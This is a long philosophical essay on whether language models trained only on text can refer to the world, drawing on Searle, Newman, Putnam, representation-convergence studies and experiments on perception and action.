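In the diagram by Floridi and colleagues, another arrow runs directly from people to the world and represents experience. The model's route never includes that arrow, and the user turns the model's output into a claim about anything. They conclude that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem by working with content that people have already grounded. They argue that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital of France.

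The mathematics doesn't establish that causal contact separates perception from text, because the human route that sets the standard also goes through texts and doesn't use the arrow for experience. The difference has to come from the person interpreting, and Floridi and colleagues argue for that in prose, appealing to perception, handling things, and the practice of giving reasons and answering for what one says. They also list ways a human might learn about Paris, such as visiting it, looking at maps, and reading documents by authors whose own words are grounded. They say each of these creates or strengthens a causal connection with the city, but a language model processes the same documents.

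It is also unclear how much they mean to deny. When they discuss Coelho Mollo and Millière, they say that any reference a model achieves is derivative, but later they say that the model has no grounding at all, only borrowed patterns. These are different conclusions. If a model's states refer to Paris only because people's words do, those states still refer to Paris.

### What people know from other people

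If borrowed grounding doesn't count, many human thoughts aren't grounded either. Nobody remembers being born, so everyone knows their date of birth from other people or from documents. Hardly anyone who has heard of Antarctica has been there. People today know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon only through a long chain of copied manuscripts, yet they are thinking about Caesar. Davidson remarks that people born after the American Civil War can't remember it, no matter how much they have heard about it. That is true, but they do think about the war, and some of what they think about it is wrong.

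So requiring first-hand contact with each thing would rule out too much, as the input-function objection did. A critic can weaken the requirement to first-hand contact with *something*. A reader who has never met Caesar has met people, crossed rivers and heard someone give orders, and can use that experience to understand the manuscripts. A language model has no such starting point. This weaker requirement is close to Quine's claim that observation sentences are the only way into a language. Testimony isn't a counterexample to it, because every human who learns from testimony has also perceived things.

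Goldstein and Levinstein offer a possible way around this problem. A sufficiently capable system could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the texts it receives, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see from the patterns those things cause. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this. The proposal also may not satisfy the critic, who could ask what gave the hypotheses their meaning. Chalmers thinks that a thinker needs no senses for the structural parts of a hypothesis, such as that one unknown thing causes another.

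Even if the critic is right about the starting point, a single stream of input that no human mind had interpreted, such as one from a camera, might be enough to supply it.

### A camera in the Chinese room

John Searle considered this possibility in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules specify. His answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

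According to the "robot reply", the program would understand if it ran inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle first observes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding is not just a matter of handling symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know either fact. To him the camera's signals are just more symbols, and he still understands nothing.

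In a commentary published with the paper, Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough to give the robot's symbols content, but thought that the right causal connections with the world would. In his view, Searle had shown only that a connection through a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

The argument also creates a problem for human perception. Suppose a tiny version of the man sat in someone's visual cortex and did the work of a few million cells, taking in impulses from the eye and passing others on. He wouldn't know that there was a cat outside, but the person would still see it. Searle's answer is that brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program. But that is a claim about what the brain is and does, not about whether camera signals have worse causes than signals from an eye.

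Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem, thought that Searle had overlooked a difference between camera signals and symbols. A man with a rule book can take a computer's place because handling symbols doesn't depend on what a machine is made of, but transduction, the physical conversion of light or pressure into signals, does. A simulated eye doesn't convert light, just as a simulated furnace doesn't heat a room. So if transduction is part of what makes a system understand, Searle faces a dilemma. If the man only receives the camera's output, he does only part of the system's work, and his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand. If he also does the camera's part, he has to convert the light himself, which means he is seeing.

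Harnad's answer works against Searle, but it is a problem for defenders of text-trained models, which have no transducers. Applying it also requires deciding where the system begins. The eye converts light into impulses, and everything behind it receives only those impulses. Transduction therefore happens inside the system if the eye is part of it, but outside if the system is only the brain. The same choice arises for a computer and its camera.

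### Sensor readings written as text

Suppose that a weather station writes the time and temperature to a file every hour, such as "07:00 11.8". An engineer trains a small network on ten years of these files to predict the next character. The network's input is text, but that text was produced without anyone looking at the weather and describing it. The air warmed a sensor, the sensor's electrical resistance changed, and a circuit turned the resistance into digits. People designed the sensor and checked it against a standard, and evolution did something comparable for the eye, but nobody interpreted each reading.

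If a probe found a state in this network that rose and fell with the afternoon heat, the borrowed-grounding argument would hardly apply to it, because the digits come from the air without passing through a mind. Floridi and colleagues would still deny that the network was grounded, since they treat pixel arrays and robot sensor data as more content. On their view, a system that connects the word "Paris" with pixels has connected one representation with another, not with the city. But the impulses in a tourist's optic nerve aren't the city either. Floridi and colleagues also contrast sensor data with the continuous, embodied experience of human beings. That difference may turn out to be important, but it is separate from causal contact.

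The format of the input doesn't help to draw the line. A grey photograph of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 307,200 numbers between 0 and 255. Typed out as digits and spaces, it takes up at most about 1.2 million characters, and a short program can turn the characters back into the photograph without losing anything. For any reversible rewriting *f* of the signals X,

I(W; f(X)) = I(W; X),

so the typed file carries exactly as much information about the world W as the photograph does. It also has the same cause. If a network trained on photographs is in causal contact with cats, so is one trained on the typed files, although it may find them harder to learn from. By contrast, "A cat is asleep on the sofa" is 27 characters long, and a person decided what to put in them.

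People with cochlear implants perceive sound through a digital code. A microphone outside the head picks up the sound, a processor encodes it, and electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve according to the code. For part of the way, the signal is a string of numbers that someone could print out. We still say that the wearer hears sounds, rather than merely receiving reports about them, even though the conversion happens outside the body.

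Whether a camera's log file is perception or text therefore depends partly on what happens to it. If the camera sends the file straight to a network that responds as the scene changes, the arrangement closely resembles the implant. If someone copies the file and another network reads it a year later, that network isn't perceiving the scene, just as someone watching an old film isn't perceiving what is in front of the camera now. The film viewer can still think about the people in the film. So although the delay counts against saying that the second network perceives, it is a poor reason to deny that the network's states are about what the camera recorded.

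Bender and Koller's unit tests, which they concede could give a learner of Java partial grounding, are another in-between case. A test that `add(2, 3)` returns 5 is a string of characters, but it pairs an expression with the value it should return. A log from running the tests would go further, since the word "passed" would depend on what the computer did and not just on what a programmer expected. Since they allow that unit tests could provide partial grounding, they can't treat a body of text as only form just because it consists of characters. Web pages also contain temperature tables, race times and earthquake readings, so the training data for a model trained on the web presumably includes many instrument readings.

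The remaining difference between perception and text is one of degree. Most sentences reach a reader after other people have selected and interpreted what they describe, often long after the event, and they leave out nearly all the detail. Vision is fast and detailed, and no other person selects or interprets the scene first. These differences are large for a novel but much smaller for a live sensor log.

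A learner may need help to recognize the log for what it is, a weakness the unit tests share. A column of numbers between 55 and 70 might record heart rates or temperatures in Fahrenheit. A causal theorist can say that the numbers are about whatever produced them, but a network that had never received anything else would have only their pattern to work from.

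## How far patterns alone fix what they are about

Some critics think that any learner given only text is in the same position as the network that had only the weather station's log. Text supplies relations among symbols, such as which words occur together and which sentences follow from which, and many different worlds could fit the same relations. On this view, the learner lacks the code, the mapping between signals and the states of the world they indicate. The critics add that the senses do better than text in this respect, and that the parity reply therefore fails.

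### The door without the code

The observer at the door knew which signal went with which state. Suppose instead that the signals read only "A" and "B", and that A is as likely to mean open as to mean closed. Each signal is still right 80% of the time, and the door is still equally likely to be open or closed. The learner now has four possibilities to weigh, all equally likely at the start. Three A's in a row affect them like this:

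| Door | Meaning of A | Chance of an A | Chance of three A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| Open | Closed | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Closed | Open | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Closed | Closed | 0.8 | 0.512 |

The two rows for an open door add up to 0.52, and so do the two rows for a closed one, so the learner's belief that the door is open stays at 0.5. A thousand A's, or any mixture of A's and B's, would also leave it there. If we swap the two states of the door and the two meanings of A at the same time, every sequence of signals keeps the same probability.

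The critics need this case for their argument because one signal here carries no information about the door, compared with 0.28 bits when the code is known. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on the signal can add any.

The learner does find out something, though. Suppose three signals arrive on Monday and three on Tuesday, and there is an even chance that someone changed the door overnight. If all six signals are A's, the odds that the door has not changed are

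½(0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶) / (0.8³ × 0.2³) ≈ 32 to 1.

The learner can be confident that the door is just as it was on Monday and still have no idea whether it is open.

The tie also depends on the even odds at the start. Suppose the learner knows that this door is closed on nine days out of ten, chosen at random, and gets one signal a day. The signal for "closed" then arrives on 74% of days (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the signal for "open" on 26%. After seven A's and three B's, the odds that A means closed are (0.74/0.26)⁴, or about 66 to 1. So the learner can work out what the signals probably mean without seeing the door. Code-breakers do much the same with a cipher that replaces each letter with another, because the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E. But they already know some English, just as the learner already knew how often the door is closed. A critic will ask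 where a text-trained model could get such knowledge.

### Russell, Newman and three objects

Philosophers had this argument about perception long before anyone trained a computer on text. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell assumed, much as Helmholtz had, that different percepts have different causes and that relations among percepts correspond to relations among their causes. He concluded that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. In his sense, two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds within one collection wherever a corresponding relation holds within the other.

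Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Suppose someone hears three notes, each higher than the last. On Russell's account, the hearer can infer that the world contains three things, and some relation that puts them in order as "lower than" orders the notes. Now take a kettle, a cat and a coin. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, including this one:

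{(kettle, cat), (cat, coin), (kettle, coin)}.

This relation puts the kettle first, the cat second and the coin third, so it has the required structure. We didn't have to move the objects or learn anything about them. Given enough objects of any kind, we can do the same for any structure, however elaborate, by pairing each of its members with an object and copying the relation across. The hearer has therefore learned only that at least three things exist.

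Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He wrote that his claim was either false or trivial, and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He added that he had always assumed percepts and their causes belong to one continuous space and time, an assumption that goes beyond structure.

Newman anticipated the obvious repair, which is to count only real relations, such as "heavier than" or "causes", and throw out lists like the one above. Someone who can tell which relations are real knows more about the world than its structure, and Russell had said that nobody knows more than that. So if text supplies only structure, and structure alone doesn't fix what the text is about, the critics still have to say what the senses add.

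Ties also occur in vision. A shaded disc, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Most people see a bump, but they see a dent if they turn the picture upside down, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Wayne Hershberger reported in 1970 that chicks he had raised in cages lit from below still responded to shading as if the light came from above, so at least in chicks the assumption seems to be inborn. To break the tie, the chicks needed more than sensory input, and evolution had apparently given them something like the learner's prior knowledge of the door.

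### Swapping the cat and the kettle

Putnam turned a similar argument on language in *Reason, Truth and History*. Imagine a world that contains only the kettle, the cat and the coin. "Felix" refers to the cat, and "asleep" applies to the cat and to nothing else, so "Felix is asleep" is true. Now reinterpret the language by swapping the cat with the kettle throughout. "Felix" refers to the kettle, "asleep" applies to the kettle and to nothing else, and the sentence is still true. If I is the original interpretation, π the swap, n any name and P any predicate, then

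I(n) ∈ I(P) exactly when π(I(n)) ∈ π(I(P)).

Relations work the same way, so no sentence changes truth value. A complete library of true sentences would fit both interpretations equally, so training on more text could not rule out either one.

The natural answer is that cats, not kettles, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is also in the library, so the swap reinterprets "cause" too, and the sentence stays true.

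David Lewis gave what has become the standard response in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), and Michael Devitt argued similarly. They hold that causation itself fixes reference, and that a theory of causation doesn't have to. In the same way, a rope tied to a boat holds it however we interpret a label that reads "This rope is tied to the boat." Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to groups of things that really resemble one another, which rules out most of Putnam's swaps. A learner with a bias towards simple hypotheses would rule out many of them too.

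If Lewis and Devitt are right, patterns don't have to fix reference on their own, for people or for models. Suppose A's in fact come from an open door. The learner's count of A's then goes up when the door is open, and a causal theorist can say that the count is about the door's being open. But the learner still can't tell anyone whether to bring a key. So causation outside the system explains what a state is about, but not how much the system can work out about it.

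Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that relations among words are enough to connect any of them to the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* agrees but adds that any reference a model achieves would have to come through those relations.

### Why richer systems fit fewer worlds

Daniel Dennett thought that worries about rearrangement shrink as systems get more complicated. His example in *True Believers* (1981) is an ordinary thermostat, which has a handful of states that we might label "too cold", "too warm" and "boiler on". With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its workings alone don't determine whether its states are about the room or the tank.

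Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat a camera that can pick out shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the means to order fuel and check the windows for draughts. An engineer could no longer move it to a water tank without rebuilding most of the inside, because a tank has no shivering occupants or windows. Dennett expects that, with enough additions, only one interpretation would work in practice. Newman's and Putnam's rearrangements would still be possible in principle, but they would require relations as contrived as the one that joins the kettle, the cat and the coin.

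Most of Dennett's additions are sensors and outputs, so the critics could say this example supports them. But one addition, the fact about Winnipeg, is the sort of thing a learner gets from text, and its connections with other facts about winter, houses and fuel narrow the possible interpretations. How much such connections can narrow them without any sensor is hard to settle in the abstract, so several people have tested this on a small vocabulary, the names of colours.

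### Learning "lavender"

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael extends Bender and Koller's story. His octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what "light", "warm" or "saturated" mean outside the text. It then comes ashore, and an islander demonstrates those three words and their opposites. The octopus can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it something and called it lavender.

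Michael asks where the octopus learned what "lavender" means, and he can accept only the answer that it learned partly underwater and partly on land. He adds that the order of learning shouldn't matter for a clever enough learner. People who read an unfamiliar word in a novel work out its meaning from what they already know, and the octopus does the same in reverse.

The demonstrations supply little information. Suppose text gives the exact position of every colour word on three scales, but not which dimension of colour each scale represents or which end is which. There are 6 ways to match the scales with the three dimensions and 8 ways to choose their directions, which leaves 48 possible codes. Picking one takes log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for the door's missing code. This figure is the same whether the octopus knows ten colour words or ten thousand.

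Bender partly agreed. In the online discussion of her paper, she said that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and get a long way, though she didn't claim that any such system exists. Michael thinks this changes the thesis from the claim that a learner can get no meaning from form to the claim that a learner needs a toehold, possibly a small one, that form doesn't contain.

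Colour is a favourable case, however, because three dimensions capture most of the differences between colours, and nobody has proposed three such scales for "promise" or "stick". Even for colour, text never gives exact positions on those dimensions.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that a learner might not need a toehold at all. He imagines a radio that learns from talk shows how colour words relate to one another, and that also has a one-pixel camera. If the layout of the words matches the layout of the camera's colours, and is lopsided enough, the two will fit together in only one way. Real colours are lopsided. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so swapping light and dark spoils the match. This is the 66-to-1 calculation again, with the camera's colours in place of the learner's knowledge of the door. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in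 *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarize Søgaard's wider case as the claim that patterns of word use are stable across languages and across the senses.

His experiment used BERT-Large, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and ResNet152, a network trained to sort photographs. He fitted a linear map from one network's representations to the other's using some pairs of pictures and words, then tested it on pictures he had held back. For 68% of these, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Because he supplied pairs, the experiment was less ambitious than the radio case, and its result is evidence more for Michael's octopus than for the radio.

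Xie and Alanwar draw a sharper distinction by comparing a word to an index in a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are alike, but the senses put the content of each entry in the person who reads the word. They see the same pattern in people born blind, who learn from language what animals look like and do worst on colour. This describes the difference well, but it doesn't explain why sensory signals should supply content when tokens don't, and Newman's argument also applies to whatever the senses supply.

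### Early tests with colours and directions

Two early studies tested whether text-only models have the layout these arguments depend on. Abdou and colleagues (2021) took 330 colour chips, placed in a space where distance tracks how different two colours look to people, and compared their arrangement with that of colour words inside models such as BERT. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

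Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 something like the octopus's lesson on land. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the design. For directions, the prompt contained small grids of 0s with a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could still label southerly and westerly ones. For colours, the prompt paired names with amounts of red, green and blue. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and a range of reds, and GPT-3 then had to name colours outside that set, such as navy blue.

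Many tables on the web list colour names with these numbers, so GPT-3 might have memorized them. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which keeps the relations among colours but makes any memorized numbers wrong. They compared this with shuffling the colours at random. They also rotated the grids, and GPT-3 quickly learned the new directions from the examples.

These models are several generations old, and the "colours" in the second study were numbers in a prompt. Still, a text-trained model could use a few examples to place words that the examples left out. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think structure like this is enough for content, because several networks of properties could share it. They suggest combining structure with other conditions, such as causal ones.

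### Do text and pictures produce the same layout?

Colour words are a tiny part of a language, and Søgaard's argument depends on the layouts matching much more widely. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks get larger and better, those that learn from different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with each kind of data as a different shadow of the same things.

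Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The language model OpenLlama and DINOv2, a vision network that learned without captions, shared 13.5% of their neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues also found that better language models agreed more with vision networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports them, reporting that what vision and language models share includes subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

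Koepke and colleagues think this evidence is much weaker than people have assumed. When a collection contains only about a thousand pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language networks fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of language models, or pairs of vision networks, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours at that size. Their example is a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision network finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose, and both are reasonable matches.

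Longer captions raised agreement, but with 100 to 250 words per picture it stopped rising well below the level that two vision networks reach with each other. Huh and colleagues had reported that agreement rises with a language model's ability, but newer models did not continue this trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision networks agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well, because the disagreement isn't confined to fine detail. Agreement between text and vision networks was 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks on how to order pictures within a category, but only 51–58% on how to order the whole collection.

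The dispute is partly over what counts as the same layout. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairings between items to measure how much agreement arises by chance. After they corrected for this, the growth in agreement largely disappeared in measures that compare entire layouts but survived in measures that compare near neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that in such small collections, the ten nearest neighbours are not very near.

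*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that the other tests don't distinguish: which items are related, and how far apart they are. The researchers joined all the items in each network into a single tree, using the shortest links that would connect everything, and compared the trees. The trees agreed on which items were linked, and agreed more for better networks. When the comparison also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement dropped and the improvement with ability faded. This is a limited setback for Søgaard, because a learner can often match two maps of a railway without knowing the distances between stations.

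In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) intervened on networks as well as comparing them. For each word, they found the direction in which changing a language model's activations would most favour that word in the output. They did the same for each category in 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without any text. Using nearly 600 category names, they fitted a single rotation from a language model's directions to a classifier's, and tested it on 120 categories they had left out.

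Adding a language model's rotated direction for a category to the classifier's activations multiplied the odds of that category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Adding the classifier's rotated direction to the language model had 20% of the effect of the language model's own direction. The effect had the expected sign in all 437 pairs of networks, whichever network the direction came from. However, about two-thirds of the effect spilled over to related categories.

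These classifiers had never processed a sentence, but language had still shaped what they learned. People had sorted the training photographs into named categories, so the classifiers learned to draw the same distinctions as English nouns. When Murphy and Brostow tried networks like DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without such categories, the agreement did not appear.

There are other reasons to doubt that the world explains all of the convergence. Koepke and colleagues expect some of it to come from overlapping internet data, because people photograph and write about the same things. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studies agreement among language models and attributes what remains after training to similar architectures and similar text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection, similar to Newman's. It argues that unless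 something settles what a network's states are about, a match between two networks may be a spurious correlation that researchers have mistaken for representation.

The layouts don't need to be identical to break a code, though. The learner at the door reached odds of 66 to 1 from ten unreliable signals, and an overlap of 0.8% across 15 million pictures is still far above chance. That might be enough to match "car" with cars, even if it could never match a description of one car with the right photograph. This remains a guess, because nearly all of these experiments use known pairs at some stage. Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched pictures with words without using any pairs, but Koepke and colleagues note that the study used small sets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and doubt that such results extend to realistic data.

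### Kind or degree

This gap, too, looks mostly like one of degree. Newman's and Putnam's rearrangements apply to percepts as much as to sentences, and in both cases something besides the pattern has to exclude them. But sight supplies much more pattern than reading does. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second and that the human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million. At those rates, one second of sight delivers as much information as two and a half to four days of nonstop reading. A language model makes up part of the difference in volume, because it trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a person takes in by age 20. But more text doesn't supply details that writers leave out, such as the pose of a car.

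In a few cases, text fits two interpretations equally well, and there the critics can point to a difference in kind between text and perception. Martin Gardner described one such case in *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964). People on Earth try to explain "left" by radio to listeners on a distant planet, without sending pictures or pointing to anything both groups can see. They can say that most people write with the right hand, that the heart lies slightly to the left, and that someone who faces north has east on the right. All of these sentences would be equally true of a mirror-image world. In 1957, physicists published the first experiment that comes out differently in a mirror, on the decay of radioactive cobalt. A message could describe that experiment, but the listeners would have to carry it out to learn which side is left.

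A model trained only on text is in the listeners' position. It can learn every relation between "left" and "right" and still be unable to tell which is which in a photograph. More text won't change that, but one labelled picture of a left-hand glove would, because the model is missing only one bit of information. The learner at the door is also missing one bit, and could get it by pushing the door.

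## Whether acting on the world makes the difference

A person who wonders what is behind a curtain can pull it aside, which changes what they see next. But when a language model trains on text, its predictions don't change the next word, because someone finished writing the document before training began.

Some critics think a system's states can be about the world only if its input history depends partly on its own actions. They say a perceiver's input history does, while a text corpus is fixed before the learner receives any of it.

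### Signals alone, and signals with actions

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the signals a system receives, and let z be its state after t of them. For a model training on text,

z = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

A perceiver also acts between signals, and its nervous system keeps track of the commands it sends to the muscles. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions, then

z = g(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ).

This seems to contradict the parity reply, because the perceiver's state now depends on something besides signals. But the actions have to come from somewhere. Suppose that what a person does depends on the state they are in. Their first action then depends only on x₁, so their state after the second signal depends only on x₁ and x₂, and the same reasoning works for every later step. The actions drop out, and the state is a function of the signals after all. (If random noise in the nervous system also affects what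 the person does, the noise has to go on the list of inputs.)

The real difference between text and perception is how the signals arise. Both the next word in a document and the next thing a perceiver sees depend on the world, but the word also depends on the person who wrote it, while what the perceiver sees also depends on where the perceiver has just looked. Like causal contact, this difference concerns the source of the input, so critics who rely on it still need to explain why it matters for meaning.

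### Movement as experiment

Helmholtz thought that people learn what their sensations signify by moving. In *The Facts in Perception* he observed that an impulse to move the eyes or hands changes some of what a person is aware of but not the rest. If you turn your head, the view changes, but your memories and moods don't. People come to treat whatever changes in this way as belonging to things in space. He described each movement as an experiment that tests whether the person has understood how the appearances are connected.

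In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) built a theory of seeing on this idea. They use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules that connect a perceiver's movements with the resulting changes in sensation. For example, when a person walks forward, the pattern on the retina expands, and when they blink, it goes blank. Neither a blink nor an eye movement affects what they hear, but turning the head changes which ear a sound reaches first. On this theory, seeing is a way of exploring the world, and the perceiver's mastery of the rules for vision makes it seeing rather than hearing or touching.

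O'Regan and Noë give the example of engineers operating a remote-controlled submarine at the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has scrambled the control cable, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the buttons no longer do what they used to. The engineers should be able to work out which buttons move the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors by pressing buttons and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position with its nerve impulses.

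This is the problem of the unknown code again, and action looks like a way to solve it. O'Regan and Noë give one case where it does. When an eye moves along a long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the signal doesn't change. That would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve at random. A perceiver can therefore learn something about straightness without knowing the code.

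However, the signal also stays the same when the eye is still, or when it moves across a blank wall. So the perceiver has to know that the eye moved, and needs other movements for comparison. The engineers already know that the vessel has cameras and arms, and roughly what each should do. O'Regan and Noë grant that the brain starts without labels on its outgoing nerves as well as its incoming ones, which makes its problem harder than the engineers'.

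Their theory is also hard for the critics to use. It mainly concerns what visual experience is like, and O'Regan and Noë deny that a detailed internal picture of the world produces that experience. Someone who accepts this has little reason to look for meaning in the internal states of either people or language models.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, apply the point about action to AI. They work with active inference, a theory closely related to Hohwy's account of the predicting brain. They accept that brains and generative AI systems both rely on models that predict their input. But a living thing's model also has to capture and control how its actions affect its senses, whereas the models that AI systems learn passively don't. Living things can therefore intervene in the world to test their best models,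 and Pezzulo and colleagues consider this essential to developing genuine understanding.

Training on text also tests a model's predictions, once for every token, but the model can't choose the tests. A child who isn't sure whether a cup is empty can tip it over, while a text-trained model depends on a document that happens to contain the answer. Being able to choose tests makes action valuable, but it isn't enough to support Pezzulo and colleagues' stronger claim that understanding can't develop without action.

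### Pushing the door

The door example shows how much a learner can find out from its own test. Suppose the learner who didn't know whether A meant open or closed, and whose signals are right 80% of the time, now pushes the door. The learner knows that a push leaves the door open 90% of the time, and the next signal is A.

If A means open, the chance of getting an A after a push is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

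If A means closed, it is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The two meanings were equally likely before the push, so the probability that A means open rises from 0.50 to 0.74. After three independent trials of this kind, each with an A, it is

0.74³ / (0.74³ + 0.26³) ≈ 0.96.

Three pushes have brought the learner close to breaking a code that a thousand signals could not break. This is the critics' best case. But a learner who never touches the door, and knows only that it is open 90% of the time, gets the same numbers from the same signals. For this learner, too, the chance of an A is 0.74 if A means open and 0.26 if A means closed. One A therefore gives a probability of 0.74 that A means open, and three A's on separate occasions give 0.96.

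What breaks the tie in both cases is the 90%, which the learner has to know beforehand. To see this, suppose there are two buttons beside the door. One leaves it open 90% of the time and the other leaves it closed 90% of the time, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The learner presses the left button three times and gets three A's:

| Left button | Meaning of A | Chance of one A | Chance of three A's |
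|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Open | 0.74 | 0.405 |
| Opens | Closed | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| Closes | Open | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| Closes | Closed | 0.74 | 0.405 |

The two rows in which A means open have the same total as the two in which it means closed, so the learner is back at 0.50. A learner who already knows what actions do can use that knowledge by acting, but acting doesn't supply it. The brain's outgoing nerves are unlabelled, so it starts out closer to the learner with two buttons than to the one who knows what a push does. If it does better, that is because evolution has built something in, or because the signals have a lopsided structure like the one that helped with colours.

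After trying both buttons enough times, the learner with two buttons does learn how to get an A and how to get a B. Someone who had only watched the signals could not know this. Someone who had watched a caretaker press the buttons, without knowing why the caretaker chose each one, could not know it either, because the caretaker might press the left one only when the door is already open. A learner who tosses a coin to decide which button to press can rule this out. So acting is a good way to find out what causes what, but that is different from finding out what a signal means.

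### Kittens on a carousel

The best-known evidence that perceivers need to act comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They took ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten pulled the carousel round by walking, while the other rode in a basket on the opposite side. A linkage copied the walker's movements to the rider, so both received much the same visual stimulation.

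Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens avoided the deep side, but the passive kittens gave no sign of telling the two sides apart. In terms of the two functions, both kittens in each pair had nearly the same x's, but only the active one had a's that went with them.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether passive transport had simply made the riders timid or clumsy. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later succeeded on the cliff with the eye it had used while walking but failed with the other, which a general reluctance to move can't explain.

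Attention might explain the original result, which researchers had trouble replicating. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues wondered whether the riders had just been bored. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch racing round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group walked, but both could tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had a similar amount of light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

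Held also had volunteers look through prisms that shifted everything to one side. They adjusted when they walked about, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They didn't adjust when they propelled the wheelchair themselves either, so only some kinds of action helped. Other laboratories then found that people could adjust without moving at all, for instance when they could see that their hand was not where they felt it to be. By the late 1970s the usual view was that a person's own movements help with this kind of learning but aren't essential. The psychologist Irvin Rock argued that movement matters only because it lets a perceiver register certain information. This is also why the passive learner at the door got the same result as the active one.

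Even if Held and Hein were right about the kittens, they tested behaviour. Their test shows that the riders hadn't learned to use what they saw to guide their feet. Nobody at the time concluded that the riders' visual states were about nothing, and the test doesn't show that.

### Seeing with the skin of the back

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a device that turned pictures into touch. A television camera controlled a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating tips in the back of a dentist's chair. The tips vibrated against the sitter's skin where the picture was bright. Six blind people trained with it extensively, aiming the camera themselves. They learned to recognize common objects, such as a telephone and a cup, and to describe how several objects were arranged on a table.

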